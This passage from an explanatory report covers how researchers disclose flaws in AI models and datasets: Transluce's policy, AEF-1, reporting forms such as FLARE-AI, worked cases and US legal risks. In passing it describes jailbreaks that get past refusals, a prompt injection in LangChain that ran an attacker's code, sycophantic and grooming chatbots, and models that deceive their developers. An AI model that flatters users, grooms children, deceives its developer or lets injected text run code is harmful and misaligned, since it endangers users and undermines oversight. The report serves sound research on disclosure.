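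Shevlane and Dafoe's argument has held up less well for flaws in hosted models. They were mainly discussing research that gives people a new ability, such as imitating a voice, which society at large has to defend against. By their own criteria, the case for disclosure is stronger when one party can impose a fix centrally, as the company that controls ChatGPT can. They also expected, reasonably in 2020, that large technology companies would often be the most likely to discover what defenders need to know. But outsiders found the 2023 and 2024 flaws, in products that their makers had good reason to test.

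The warning applies most strongly to open weights, because strangers can exploit a flaw in them and nobody can deliver a defence to every copy. The master keys posed much the same problem.

### Transluce's policy as a worked rule

Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated on 27 August 2026, turns these distinctions into rules. Transluce is an American nonprofit that tests AI systems and publishes the results. It divides what it finds into security vulnerabilities and behavioural flaws. To count as a security vulnerability, a reproducible problem has to pass three tests:

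- the problem is clearly defined, and there is wide agreement that it is undesirable;
- malicious people could exploit it to cause concrete harm soon, and it would give them meaningful help;
- a specific technical fix exists, and the developer could feasibly make it.

Ordinary break-ins and data leaks usually pass this test, but Transluce thinks most ways of getting a model to break its rules do not. It makes an exception for a small minority, such as methods that unlock help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and universal jailbreaks, which get past a model's refusals on almost any subject.

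Transluce generally tells the developer about a security vulnerability first. If the system is publicly available, it normally publishes within 60 days of that notice. The two can agree to wait longer if the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the problem. If the flaw probably affects other companies' systems, Transluce may also tell those companies and the platforms that host the models.

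Behavioural flaws include sycophancy (flattering users and agreeing with them too readily), manipulation, deception, hate speech and the sexual grooming of minors. Transluce decides case by case whether to give the developer any notice of these flaws. It considers whether the problem has a specific fix or is an unsolved scientific one, whether the developer is likely to fix it during the embargo, and whether silence in the meantime would help or harm the public.

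The third test matters most because it limits Transluce's fixed timetable to flaws that can feasibly be fixed. But an outsider often can't tell whether a fix is feasible. The developer can, but it has a reason to say that a fix is on the way if it wants a 60-day embargo, or to call the problem unsolved if it wants to avoid blame for delay. Transluce could reduce the risk of being misled by asking for a dated repair plan before it agrees to wait.

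The policy also has five exceptions:

- **Information hazard.** Transluce may withhold details whose publication would foreseeably do more harm than good. Its examples include instructions for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and child sexual abuse material. It mentions open-weight models in particular, because nobody could feasibly patch them. It may give the developer more detail than the public.
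- **Evaluation integrity.** Transluce may keep back some of the inputs that trigger a flaw, so that it can check the repair.
- **Developers that don't cooperate.** A company may get no notice if it lacks a reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbor, or has repeatedly retaliated against researchers.
- **Binding agreements.** If a developer gives Transluce special access under a confidentiality agreement, the agreement may override the policy.
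- **Privacy.** Transluce may remove sensitive personal information that it comes across.

Keeping back some of the inputs that trigger a flaw makes it possible to test whether the developer has corrected it. If Transluce has 200 such inputs, it might send the developer 150. The model will still fail on the other 50 if the developer only blocked the inputs it received, but should pass on nearly all of them if the developer corrected the behaviour. The drawback is that other researchers can't fully repeat the test.

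The exception for hostile developers is harder to defend. If the repair takes 60 days either way, publishing without notice does ten times as much harm at the rates given earlier, and the company's users bear nearly all of it. The threat of immediate publication may still persuade companies to treat researchers better, which would protect users later. But a finder who fears retaliation could ask a coordinator to deliver the report under the coordinator's name, which would protect the finder without exposing anyone else.

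### AEF-1 and the policies of other evaluators

Transluce wrote its policy to be consistent with AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluators that the AI Evaluator Forum issued on 4 December 2025. Under AEF-1's requirement 5.4, as Transluce describes it, evaluators must publish and follow a disclosure policy for the vulnerabilities they discover in independent evaluations. Developers then know what to expect before a dispute starts, which was also rain forest puppy's reason for announcing his rules in 2000.

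The rest of AEF-1 covers the conditions for calling an evaluation independent. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) write that evaluators need at least open-ended access to question the system, enough computing power and time, and freedom to choose their methods and present their results. They observe that the standard assumes an evaluator already has enough access to be assessed. It was evidently written for organisations, not for a student who finds a flaw by chance and would not fill in its checklist.

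Transluce founded and chairs the forum, as Transluce's *Governance* page states. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists the evaluation group METR, RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio among the other founding members. The European AI Office has endorsed the standard's key provisions.

Critics doubt that the AEF-1 standard secures the promised independence. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, notes that its checklist covers whether evaluation staff work for the developer at the same time, but not whether they recently left it or have an offer from it. In METR's assessment of Anthropic before the company's stock market listing, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and the answer to the question about concurrent employment was still "No". Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 can't deal with evaluators' hope of being invited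 back.

His examples concern the findings of evaluations, but the same pressures apply to decisions about when to disclose a flaw. An evaluator who decides case by case whether to warn the public has more room to favour a company than one bound by a fixed deadline. Transluce's treatment of behavioural flaws would be more reassuring if Transluce also promised to publish its reasons whenever it keeps such a flaw private.

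Other organisations draw the lines differently.

| Organisation | What the rule covers | Limit on waiting | What may stay unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transluce | Flaws in AI systems it evaluates | Normally 60 days for security vulnerabilities, none fixed for behaviour | Hazardous details, some test inputs, personal data |
| FAR.AI | Insights from its consulting for AI developers and others | None stated | Whatever would cause clear safety harm, and confidential client information |
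| Anthropic | Flaws it finds in other people's software | From January 2027, 30 or 45 days, or 7 if attackers are already using the flaw | Full technical details, for 30 days after a patch |
| METR | One review of an Anthropic risk report, under special access | Not applicable | Any non-public information Anthropic chose to redact |

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety and consults for developers, reserves the right in *We are committed to transparency* to withhold a finding to prevent clear safety harm, such as from an unpatched vulnerability. It will not withhold a finding to spare a company competitive harm. This distinction is useful because companies can easily present an embarrassment as a danger. But if a model's weights are open, waiting for a patch would delay publication indefinitely, and FAR.AI sets no deadline for publishing anyway.

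It refuses any agreement that would stop it from commenting freely on publicly available models. Its confidentiality agreements can still cover unreleased models, so a flaw it finds before launch may stay private if the client wants.

An evaluator can agree to redactions and still tell readers about them. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR explains that Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, but METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing information. Readers of a redacted flaw report would benefit from the same two statements.

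Anthropic's policy covers software, not its own models, but two of its rules would also work well for models. The seven-day limit for flaws that attackers are already using makes sense because secrecy protects little once the harm has begun. And from January 2027, if a maintainer doesn't reply, the company will aim to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of the previous 30. Someone who reports a flaw to an AI company and gets no reply could do the same.

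### Behaviour that nobody knows how to fix

Some flaws, such as sycophancy, have no complete remedy. OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025, but no developer knows how to guarantee that a model will never tell a vulnerable person what they want to hear. Should a finder who measures such behaviour give the developer 60 days before publishing the findings?

The argument against waiting for a fix is that people can protect themselves even if the developer can't repair the flaw. A parent can take an app off a child's phone, a clinic can buy a different product, and a user who knows that a chatbot flatters can discount its praise. An embargo doesn't help them if no repair is coming. Publicity can also reveal that a supposedly hard problem was partly the developer's choice. In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal guidelines had allowed its chatbots to engage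 in romantic conversations with children. Meta removed those passages after Reuters asked about them.

Those who favour restraint reply that attackers can keep using a flaw that has no fix. If a finder shows how to make a chatbot manipulate people, fraudsters can copy the method for as long as the behaviour lasts, and most users will never read the warning. This is Shevlane and Dafoe's reasoning about defences, and it is stronger when the developer cannot repair the model.

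The two sides are mostly thinking of different flaws. When no fix is expected, the test for copied datasets applies here too. A warning is better than permanent silence if the share of harm it prevents is greater than 1 − *a*/*b*, where *a* and *b* are again the daily harm before and after publication. Sycophancy hurts users even without an attacker, so publication hardly raises the harm. If *b* is 1.1 times *a*, the warning is worth issuing if it prevents more than about 9% of the harm. For a method that mainly serves attackers, *b* might be 50 times *a*, and the warning would have to prevent more than 98%.

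The absence of a fix is a reason to publish a flaw immediately if it can cause harm without anyone intending it, and a reason to withhold the details indefinitely if the harm requires someone who means to cause it. This is close to Transluce's third factor, which is whether public knowledge would help people choose safer products without giving malicious actors much help.

If a finder tests only one chatbot and publishes a bad result, users may move to an untested rival that behaves worse. Testing several products side by side reduces that risk. Readers also need to know what kind of user the test was meant to represent. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), notes that some evaluations imitate typical users while others imitate experts or people with bad intentions. A failure that appears in ordinary conversation calls for a much more prominent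 warning than one that took a specialist a week to produce.

### A companion chatbot that grooms children

Suppose a finder poses as a 13-year-old to test a hosted companion chatbot, an app that acts as a friend or partner. In 30 of 100 ordinary conversations, the chatbot steers the talk towards sex and asks her to keep it secret from her parents.

Under Transluce's tests, the problem is well defined and almost everyone would condemn it. A fix is probably feasible, because the company could switch off romantic role-play for anyone who appears to be a child. But the problem fails the second test because the harm doesn't depend on a malicious outsider. It counts as a behavioural flaw, a category in which Transluce includes the grooming of minors, so the 60-day limit doesn't apply. Many people would nevertheless consider the problem far more urgent than a data leak that the limit does cover.

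The case-by-case factors still lead to a sensible result. A partial fix exists and might take a few days. Silence leaves children talking to the chatbot, while a warning lets parents remove it and teaches predators very little. If each day of silence allows one unit of harm, 60 days allow 60 units. With immediate publication, the total would be slightly lower, at 60 × 1.1 × 0.9 = 59.4 units, even if publication didn't speed up the company's fix, raised the daily harm by a tenth, and led parents to prevent only a tenth of the harm.

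That margin is tiny, and the main advantage of publishing is speed. The finder should tell the company at once and say that she will publish within about a week, a deadline borrowed from Anthropic's rule for flaws that are already being exploited. If the company switches off the behaviour sooner, she can publish then. Her report should name the product and version, the age she gave and the failure rate. It should leave out the sexual passages, since readers don't need them to act and Transluce's information-hazard exception would cover the worst of them.

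The company may object that the story will drive customers to its competitors. Under FAR.AI's rule that would be no reason to wait.

### Biological-weapons detail from open weights

Now suppose a different finder, a trained biologist, discovers that an open-weight model gives accurate, detailed help with making a dangerous pathogen. Thousands of people have downloaded the model.

The first two of Transluce's tests are easy to pass, but the third is not. The developer can correct its next model and any copy on its own servers, but not the copies people have already downloaded. Read literally, the policy would class this as a behavioural flaw, like flattery, even though Transluce lists biological capabilities among the safeguard weaknesses it treats as security matters. The classification makes little difference, because the information-hazard exception applies either way and overrides the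 60 days.

The finder should therefore never publish the model's answers or the inputs that produced them. Waiting for a patch, as FAR.AI's example suggests, would also mean never publishing them, since no patch will reach every copy. She can give the developer enough detail to confirm the problem and hold back its next release. She can also tell the platforms that host the model, which can stop offering it. Government specialists can check her claim without publishing the evidence.

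Whether to name the model publicly is harder to decide. From the name alone, people with bad intentions would know which file to download. This would most help the people Shevlane and Dafoe worried about, who are skilled enough to use the answers but not to work them out alone. But without the name, companies that have built the model into their products can't replace it, and other hosts can't act. A reasonable order would be to warn the main hosts privately, give them a few days to decide, and then publish the name with a general statement of the danger. If the details would raise the daily harm fiftyfold but the general statement would raise it by only 2%, the statement would need to prevent only about 2% of the harm to be worthwhile.

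These figures are invented, and averages are a poor guide when the worst outcome is an epidemic. A finder who can't estimate how much the name would help an attacker should leave that decision to people who can.

Outsiders would then have to trust a claim they can't test, as Intel's customers did in 2001. An independent group with suitable clearance could repeat the test and say publicly whether it agrees. Transluce's policy sets no date for reconsidering material withheld under this exception, and it is hard to think of a suitable date for instructions of this kind.

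## Where should a report go, and what should it contain?

Many of the AI flaw researchers Longpre and colleagues talked to did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting forms, and even fewer knew about coordinators such as CERT/CC. According to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), the usual result is that finders either email the developer and hear no more about it or complain on social media, and neither reliably gets the flaw fixed.

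Two proposals, from 2024 and 2025, shaped most later attempts to improve on this.

### Appealing against the developer's verdict

If a vendor of ordinary software rejects a bug report, the finder can publish it and let others reproduce the bug. That works less well for a hosted model, because the developer may be the only one who can check the claim. Cattell and colleagues also worried that someone with a political agenda could pick out a few damaging outputs and present them as proof of bias.

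Their answer, Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, relies on the model card, a document in which a developer describes a model. The card would state what the model is for and which weaknesses the developer doesn't expect to fix within a year. A report would then go through these steps:

1. The finder submits sample inputs and outputs and explains how they contradict the card.
2. The developer checks that the samples support the claim.
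3. The developer decides whether the behaviour breaks a promise in the card. It can ask for more data if the samples are too few or badly chosen.
4. If the developer rejects the report, the finder can appeal to an independent panel, which may look at confidential data that the developer won't show the finder.

After accepting a report, the developer would keep the samples and rerun them on later versions, since retraining can bring a flaw back.

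Suppose a developer promises in a malware detector's card that it misses at most 10% of malicious files. A finder tests 200 such files and the detector misses 34. At a true rate of 10%, she would expect about 20 misses, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 4.2, so chance alone would produce 34 or more misses less than once in 500 tests. But this calculation assumes she drew the files at random. If she chose files that looked hard to detect, 34 misses don't contradict the card, and the panel could ask the developer for a fairer sample.

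The scheme's weakness is that the developer writes the card, so a developer that promises little has few reportable flaws. Cattell and his co-authors acknowledge that the card for one Mistral model was too sparse to use. They suggest adding a use to the card's scope once enough people rely on the model for it, but don't say how many is enough.

Organisers tried the approach at the hacking conference DEF CON in 2024. Participants received model cards and wrote statistical reports, and a panel settled disputes. Longpre and colleagues think the event showed that the approach is feasible. But the vendor had agreed in advance to respond, so the event is weaker evidence about companies that would rather not hear from outsiders.

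### The 2025 flaw report

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper, sets fewer requirements for the model card and more for the report itself. In their summary of the paper, Longpre and Appel say a flaw report should include the system, the time, a description of the flaw, how to reproduce it, the policies it violates, and tags that help the recipient judge its urgency. If the flaw is a kind of output, the finder should also state how often it appears in response to relevant prompts.

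The paper pairs the form with rules that finders should avoid harming users, protect people's privacy and report responsibly. In return, it recommends that developers offer a safe harbor and a proper reporting programme instead of an email address. Finders should be able to stay anonymous and still discuss the fix with the developer. Rewards, which mostly go to people who find security bugs, should also cover safety flaws.

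The most ambitious part is a Disclosure Coordination Center. It would forward reports because many flaws are "transferable", meaning that a flaw in one system often turns up in others with similar training data or design. It would also set the publication date for sensitive flaws and consider requests for more time.

Such a centre would have to persuade rival companies to accept its dates, and it would hold reports of unfixed flaws that attackers would want to steal. In April 2025 the team was discussing a pilot with possible partners and planning a prototype website for the form.

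### Existing places to report

Before building the form, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems, including four run by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Only three accepted anonymous reports. Nine offered a route to public disclosure, and eight had some process for sharing reports with other organisations. Only the AI Incident Database gave guidance on CSAM.

The table shows six of the 12, as they stood between mid-2025 and January 2026.

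| Recipient | What it mainly takes | Required fields | Fields in all | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security form | Vulnerabilities in its own systems | 4 | 7 | No |
| Anthropic's security form | Vulnerabilities in its own systems | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities in any system | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS | Incidents in any AI system, above all attacks | 15 | 53 | No |
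| AVID | Vulnerabilities and hazards in any AI system | 6 | 13–19 | No |
| AI Incident Database | Harms that the news media have reported | 7 | 19 | Yes |

A form with more fields can collect less information. OpenAI's security form had seven fields and covered 11 kinds of information, while its form for harmful content had at least 12 fields and covered only eight. Developers told the researchers that to repair a flaw, they need to know the model's version and how the finder accessed it, for instance through the website, the API or another company's product. Most forms collected only the model's name. Recipients of reports also said it was critical to know whether a flaw was already public, but only CERT/CC and Google asked for this.

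The recipients do different jobs. A finder should go to CERT/CC when a flaw affects several vendors or when a vendor doesn't answer. The AI Incident Database collects news stories, which helps people see which harms recur, but it isn't set up to get anything fixed. AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, sorts failures into security, ethics and performance. MITRE ATLAS catalogues the methods attackers use against AI systems so that defenders can prepare. Cattell and his co-authors object that the AI Incident Database and AVID offer neither coordinated disclosure nor a way for the developer to reply.

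The host is usually the best second recipient for a report about a flaw in a dataset or open-weight model, because it may be able to reach a maintainer who has stopped answering email.

Some of these organisations exist to publish reports, so a finder who sends the same detailed report to a developer and a public database on the same day may accidentally end the embargo. It is safer to first tell those who can repair the flaw, and to tell the databases after publication.

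### Do CVE numbers fit?

For ordinary software, a report often leads to a CVE number, an identifier in the public catalogue that MITRE manages. The US government's version also gives a standard name for the affected product, the type of weakness and a severity score. A company can look up its products and see at once whether it has to act.

CVE numbers work well for the conventional software around a model. Flaws in the programming libraries NumPy, TensorFlow and PyTorch have received them. So has a flaw in LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models, that allowed text sent to the model to make the application run an attacker's code.

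Flaws in the model itself fit less well, and two cases that Cattell and colleagues describe were handled inconsistently. Researchers got a CVE number for a flaw in Proofpoint's email filter, which revealed enough of its scoring for an outsider to build a copy of the model and practise attacks on it. When another group found a way past Cylance's malware detector, CERT/CC published a note about it, but the flaw got no CVE number.

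Chatbot flaws are hard to record as CVE entries, partly because an entry describes a product version that either has the weakness or doesn't. A chatbot may give a dangerous answer 3% of the time, and its developer may change it overnight without a new version number. An open-weight model is easier to identify because its files stay the same. The CVE system mostly excludes datasets, since MITRE's definition covers software, firmware, hardware and services. Someone who finds medical records in a text collection is therefore unlikely to get a CVE number, but that doesn't mean the flaw is minor.

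### Filling in the FLARE-AI form

After their survey, Longpre and colleagues built a reporting form called FLARE-AI. They consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including nine people from AI developers, 14 academics and four from coordinating bodies. Finders wanted a short form and recipients wanted a detailed one, so the form has six required fields and up to 30 in all, most of which appear only if earlier answers make them relevant.

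The form has eight steps, and in the first the finder answers three yes-or-no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm, for instance to people, rights or property?
- Could someone with bad intent use it?
- Does it involve real or synthetic CSAM?

The answers about harm and intent sort the report into one of four types: a real-world incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard. They also determine which questions the finder sees next. For example, she sees questions about an attacker's methods only if she has said that someone could misuse the flaw.

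If the finder answers yes to the CSAM question, FLARE-AI stops the report and directs her to the proper authorities. Child safety experts had suggested also letting her file a report that names only the model and the kind of risk. Blocking the report entirely is safer for the finder, but the developer won't learn through FLARE-AI that its model produces CSAM.

Everyone else then fills in six required fields: an identifier for the reporter, the system, the type of flaw, a description, the kinds of impact, and the time. Contact details are optional, so the identifier need not be a name. When the finder selects a system, the form shows the company's usage policies so that she can check which ones the flaw may violate. Optional fields cover the steps to reproduce the flaw, how often it occurs, who is affected, and when she plans to publish. She can enter "unknown" when she doesn't know an answer.

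At the end she downloads the report in JSON, a text format that labels every value so that a program can read it. A second version, in JSON-LD, also links the entries to other data, such as the developer's page about the model. FLARE-AI then suggests recipients based on her answers, and she can send the report to several of them at once or to none. FLARE-AI keeps no copy by default.

Finders can reasonably disagree on the questions that determine a report's type. The designers' sample report describes the 2024 extraction of weights from OpenAI's models and records that harm had already occurred. Since researchers had done the extraction and deleted the data, another finder could reasonably have answered that no harm had occurred, which would have produced a different type of report.

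FLARE-AI also automates only part of what the proposed coordination centre would do. It can deliver a report to five companies, but it has no staff to settle a disagreement if one of them wants another month. It keeps no copies of reports, which avoids creating a store of unrepaired flaws that could tempt attackers but leaves all the follow-up to the finder.

Nobody has measured whether FLARE-AI leads people to report more flaws, or whether it helps recipients handle reports faster or coordinate better. The evidence so far comes from sessions in which security researchers used early versions to report flaws they had already found. Those sessions led to better wording and the addition of missing options, but they can't show how a student with no security training would manage the form the first time. The people consulted were also mostly from North America and Europe.

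### A worked example: clinic messages in a text dataset

Suppose a finder searches a public text dataset on Hugging Face and finds 412 appointment messages from one clinic, with patients' names, telephone numbers and reasons for their visits. A developer has trained an open-weight model on the dataset. The finder picks 50 of the messages at random, gives the model each patient's name and the clinic, and asks for the patient's telephone number. The model gives the right number nine times.

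The model gave correct telephone numbers for nine of the 50 patients sampled, or 18%. The 95% confidence interval is about 10% to 31%, so the model can probably reveal the numbers of between 40 and 127 of the 412 patients. Lucky guesses can't explain nine correct numbers, but the model might have learned them from another copy of the clinic's web page. She should therefore report that the model reveals the data without claiming to know which copy it learned from.

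On FLARE-AI she answers yes to harm, because strangers have already downloaded the patients' records. She also answers yes to misuse, because a fraudster could call patients and pretend to be the clinic. She answers no to CSAM.

She should write two reports, one for the dataset and one for the model, because different people can repair each. The form is also built around AI systems. Its designers leave it to future work to handle flaws that spread through shared training data, so she has to enter the dataset as if it were a system.

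| Field | Report on the dataset | Report on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter | An email address made for this purpose | The same |
| System | Dataset name, version, file name and file hash | Model name, version, hash of the weights, how she ran it |
| Type of flaw | Personal data in training data | Model reveals personal data |
| Description | 412 messages from one clinic, with names, numbers and reasons for visits | Correct telephone number for 9 of 50 randomly chosen patients |
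| Impact | Loss of privacy, risk of fraud | The same |
| Time | When she found the messages | When she ran the test |
| Steps to reproduce (optional) | Row numbers, for the maintainer and host only | The wording of the request, with an invented name |
| Publication plan (optional) | After removal, without row numbers | After the developer has replied, with rates only |

She should not paste any of the messages into either report. The maintainer already has the dataset and needs only the row numbers, and another copy of the records in someone's inbox could leak.

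The dataset's maintainer and Hugging Face should get the dataset report first. The model's developer should get both reports, so that it can keep the messages out of its next training run. The clinic should also be told, although a form designed for AI flaws is unlikely to list it as a recipient. It can take down the page the messages came from, and because it already legitimately holds the patients' details, it can warn all 412 without a stranger having to trace them.

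If the maintainer and the host do nothing, the person reporting the problem can go to a data protection authority. CERT/CC becomes useful if several companies have trained models on the same dataset. AVID could receive a version of the report without row numbers once the official copy of the dataset is clean. A submission to the AI Incident Database should wait until there is a news story, and MITRE ATLAS is a poor match because there has been no attack.

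### Why developers seldom pass reports on

The finder in this example has to contact every developer herself, because companies seldom share reports with competitors. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats, but outsiders can't see how often members share reports like hers.

Companies have reasons to keep a report to themselves. Sharing it helps a rival without benefiting the company, and may reveal details of the company's own product. Formats differ, so someone has to rewrite the report. The finder may not have agreed to let others see it.

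Antitrust law adds another doubt because it restricts agreements between competitors. Lawyers may hesitate to approve regular meetings where rivals discuss their products' weaknesses. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) discusses a proposed bill meant to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security risks. Senators had at one stage secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026).

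Most of the 2026 argument was about letting AI companies slow down development together, which is much more contentious than flaw reports. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow this. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of antitrust experts about a similar idea. Most opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance from the authorities, such as letters telling companies in advance whether a particular plan is likely to cause legal trouble. One warned that industries have long used safety as a cover for standards that keep out competitors.

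That warning applies much less to flaw reports. Telling a rival that a certain phrasing gets past a model's refusals discloses nothing about prices or release dates, and it helps the rival compete. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. In 2014 the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission stated that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Explicitly extending this guidance to flaws in AI models would probably remove most of the doubt. An agreement to release no new models until everyone has fixed a flaw would be harder to defend, since it would delay products that customers might want.

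Antitrust law is therefore a weak excuse for not passing on a flaw report, and lack of incentive is probably a better explanation. The law matters even less if the finder or a coordinator sends the report to each company separately, because the companies then don't have to agree on anything.

### Duties to report, but no duty to reply

Governments have begun to require reports from developers. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, but an amendment has postponed the rules for these systems until December 2027 at the earliest. Makers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European AI Office.

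*The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) describes state laws in California, New York and Illinois that require developers of the most advanced models to report certain safety incidents to state authorities. California's SB 53 generally allows 15 days to report, while New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours. LaRoche criticizes the laws for not specifying what investigation must follow or what evidence the developer has to keep.

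Federal policy relies more on persuasion. In October 2026, a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). A month later, it advised agencies to limit the liability of companies that report voluntarily, for the next 12 months (Emergent, *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*). The advice offers no protection to people outside those companies who find and report problems.

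California's SB 53 instructs the state's Office of Emergency Services to provide a way for both developers and members of the public to report a critical safety incident. The law defines such incidents narrowly, and the clinic's messages would not qualify. They include deaths or injuries after someone steals a model's weights or a developer loses control of a model, and cases in which a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely.

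The EU AI Act lets anyone complain to a national market surveillance authority about a suspected breach of the Act. A finder could use this route if the flaw amounts to a breach, but many flaws don't. New York's new office for receiving developers' reports hasn't yet shown how it will treat information from outsiders.

None of the three laws in force or about to take effect in Europe, California and New York requires a developer to respond to someone who reports a problem. An AI developer can therefore meet its incident-reporting duties and still ignore a report about a flaw that hasn't yet hurt anyone. The rules for ordinary software are stricter. Cattell and his co-authors point out that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires software manufacturers to have a coordinated disclosure process, and that US civilian agencies must publish disclosure policies.

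A finder has somewhat more leverage if the incident is serious enough for California's law to cover it. The 15-day period begins when the developer discovers the incident, so a clear, dated report from an outsider may trigger it. She should keep proof of when she sent the report.

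## Can a researcher be banned, sued or prosecuted for good-faith testing?

All three can happen. AI companies have suspended researchers' accounts. Lawsuits over research are rarer, and prosecution is the least likely and most serious outcome. The table covers American law, plus European data protection law because public datasets contain so much personal data.

| Risk | What triggers it | Who can act | Main protection |
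|---|---|---|---|
| Account suspension | Requests that break the company's usage policy | The company that runs the service | An appeal, if the company offers one |
| Contract claim | Breaking terms the finder agreed to | The other party to the contract | A promise not to sue |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Getting into a computer, or part of one, without permission | Federal prosecutors, and anyone who suffers enough loss to sue | A 2021 Supreme Court ruling and a 2022 policy for prosecutors |
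| Section 1201 of the Copyright Act | Getting round a technical lock on a copyrighted work | Anyone the act injures, and prosecutors if the motive was profit | An exemption for security research |
| Data protection law | Copying or searching personal data | Regulators and the people in the data | Exceptions for research |

### Bans and broken contracts

An AI company's terms of service bind users to its usage policy, which lists what they may not ask its model to do. Someone who tests whether a chatbot will write malware therefore breaks the terms with her first request, whatever her reason. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the policies of seven developers and found that leading companies' terms prohibited research into most of the sensitive flaws.

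"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney have suspended researchers, Midjourney most often. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist Reid Southen, without warning or explanation, after he showed that its image generator reproduced copyrighted pictures. He lost hundreds of dollars in fees and had trouble opening new accounts because Midjourney also blocked credit cards and email addresses. Southen co-wrote the paper, which withholds details of most other cases to protect the researchers, so outsiders can't tell how typical his experience was.

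Some researchers also avoided trouble by testing milder subjects or by showing their results only to close contacts. The sample included only people who did the research anyway and missed anyone the terms had deterred altogether, so the deterrent probably looks weaker than it is.

A researcher who runs an open-weight model on her own machine has no account to lose. Longpre and colleagues give this as a reason so much research used Meta's Llama models.

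A company can also sue for breach of contract. It would normally have to prove a loss, and a few hundred test prompts cost it almost nothing. But the researcher has to pay for a defence even if the claim is weak. In July 2023 the social media company X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had collected posts to study hate speech. X's claims included breach of its terms of service. A federal judge dismissed the suit eight months later and found that X wanted to punish the nonprofit for its criticism.

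AI companies have made similar threats. Midjourney warned users in its terms that if their copyright infringement cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". When The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI replied that the newspaper had "hacked" ChatGPT to get its evidence.

### Hacking law after *Van Buren*

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation and exceeding authorised access. It carries both criminal and civil penalties, as Kaufman & Canoles' *Department of Justice Updates Criminal Enforcement Policy for CFAA Violations* notes, so a company can sue under the same law a prosecutor would use. A private plaintiff usually has to show losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

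Some courts used to read the act as covering people who had permission to use a computer but used it for a forbidden purpose. On that reading, breaking a website's terms could be a federal crime. The Supreme Court rejected it in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant, had taken money to look up a number plate in a police database. The court held that he had not violated the act, because his login entitled him to use that database, even though his reason was improper. The test is whether the user was allowed to access that part of the computer.

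A researcher who types a jailbreak into a chatbot she has an account for is using access she already has. Her prompt changes what the model writes but doesn't usually let her into anything that was closed to her, though it does if it makes an AI agent open another customer's files. The ruling therefore makes a CFAA case over ordinary model testing weak, though not hopeless, because the court didn't decide whether a written rule can put something off limits or only a technical barrier can.

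Two other kinds of testing are riskier. One is opening a new account after a ban. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), an appeals court held that a company acted without authorisation when it kept using the site after Facebook sent it a letter telling it to stop. The other is trying out leaked passwords or keys, which is risky because a login is the clearest example of a gate. When Truffle Security scanned Common Crawl for keys, its software tried each one against the service it belonged to. A finder who only counts strings that look like keys avoids this risk but can't say how many still work.

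### The 2022 charging policy

On 19 May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. Morrison Foerster's *Justice Department Revises Cyber Crime Charging Policy to Shield Good-Faith Security Research* describes the policy as formalizing the department's long-standing informal position. *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases* defines such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct "a security flaw or vulnerability" in good faith. The researcher must also design the work to avoid harm and use the findings mainly to improve security or safety.

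That wording fits Truffle Security's scan quite well. It fits the companion chatbot that grooms children much less well, because the flaw is what the chatbot says and nobody has broken into anything. Ilona Cohen, chief legal officer of HackerOne, which runs bug-reporting programmes for others, said the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research" (Johnson, 2026, *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*). HackerOne had asked the department to explain how the policy applies to AI, but had not received an answer by January 2026.

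Jones Day's *Department of Justice Significantly Revises Policy on Charging CFAA Violations* (2022) describes a less well-known part of the policy that may help the chatbot's tester more: the department will also decline most cases in which someone only went beyond what a contract allowed. A tester who gives a false age to test the chatbot has probably only gone beyond the contract.

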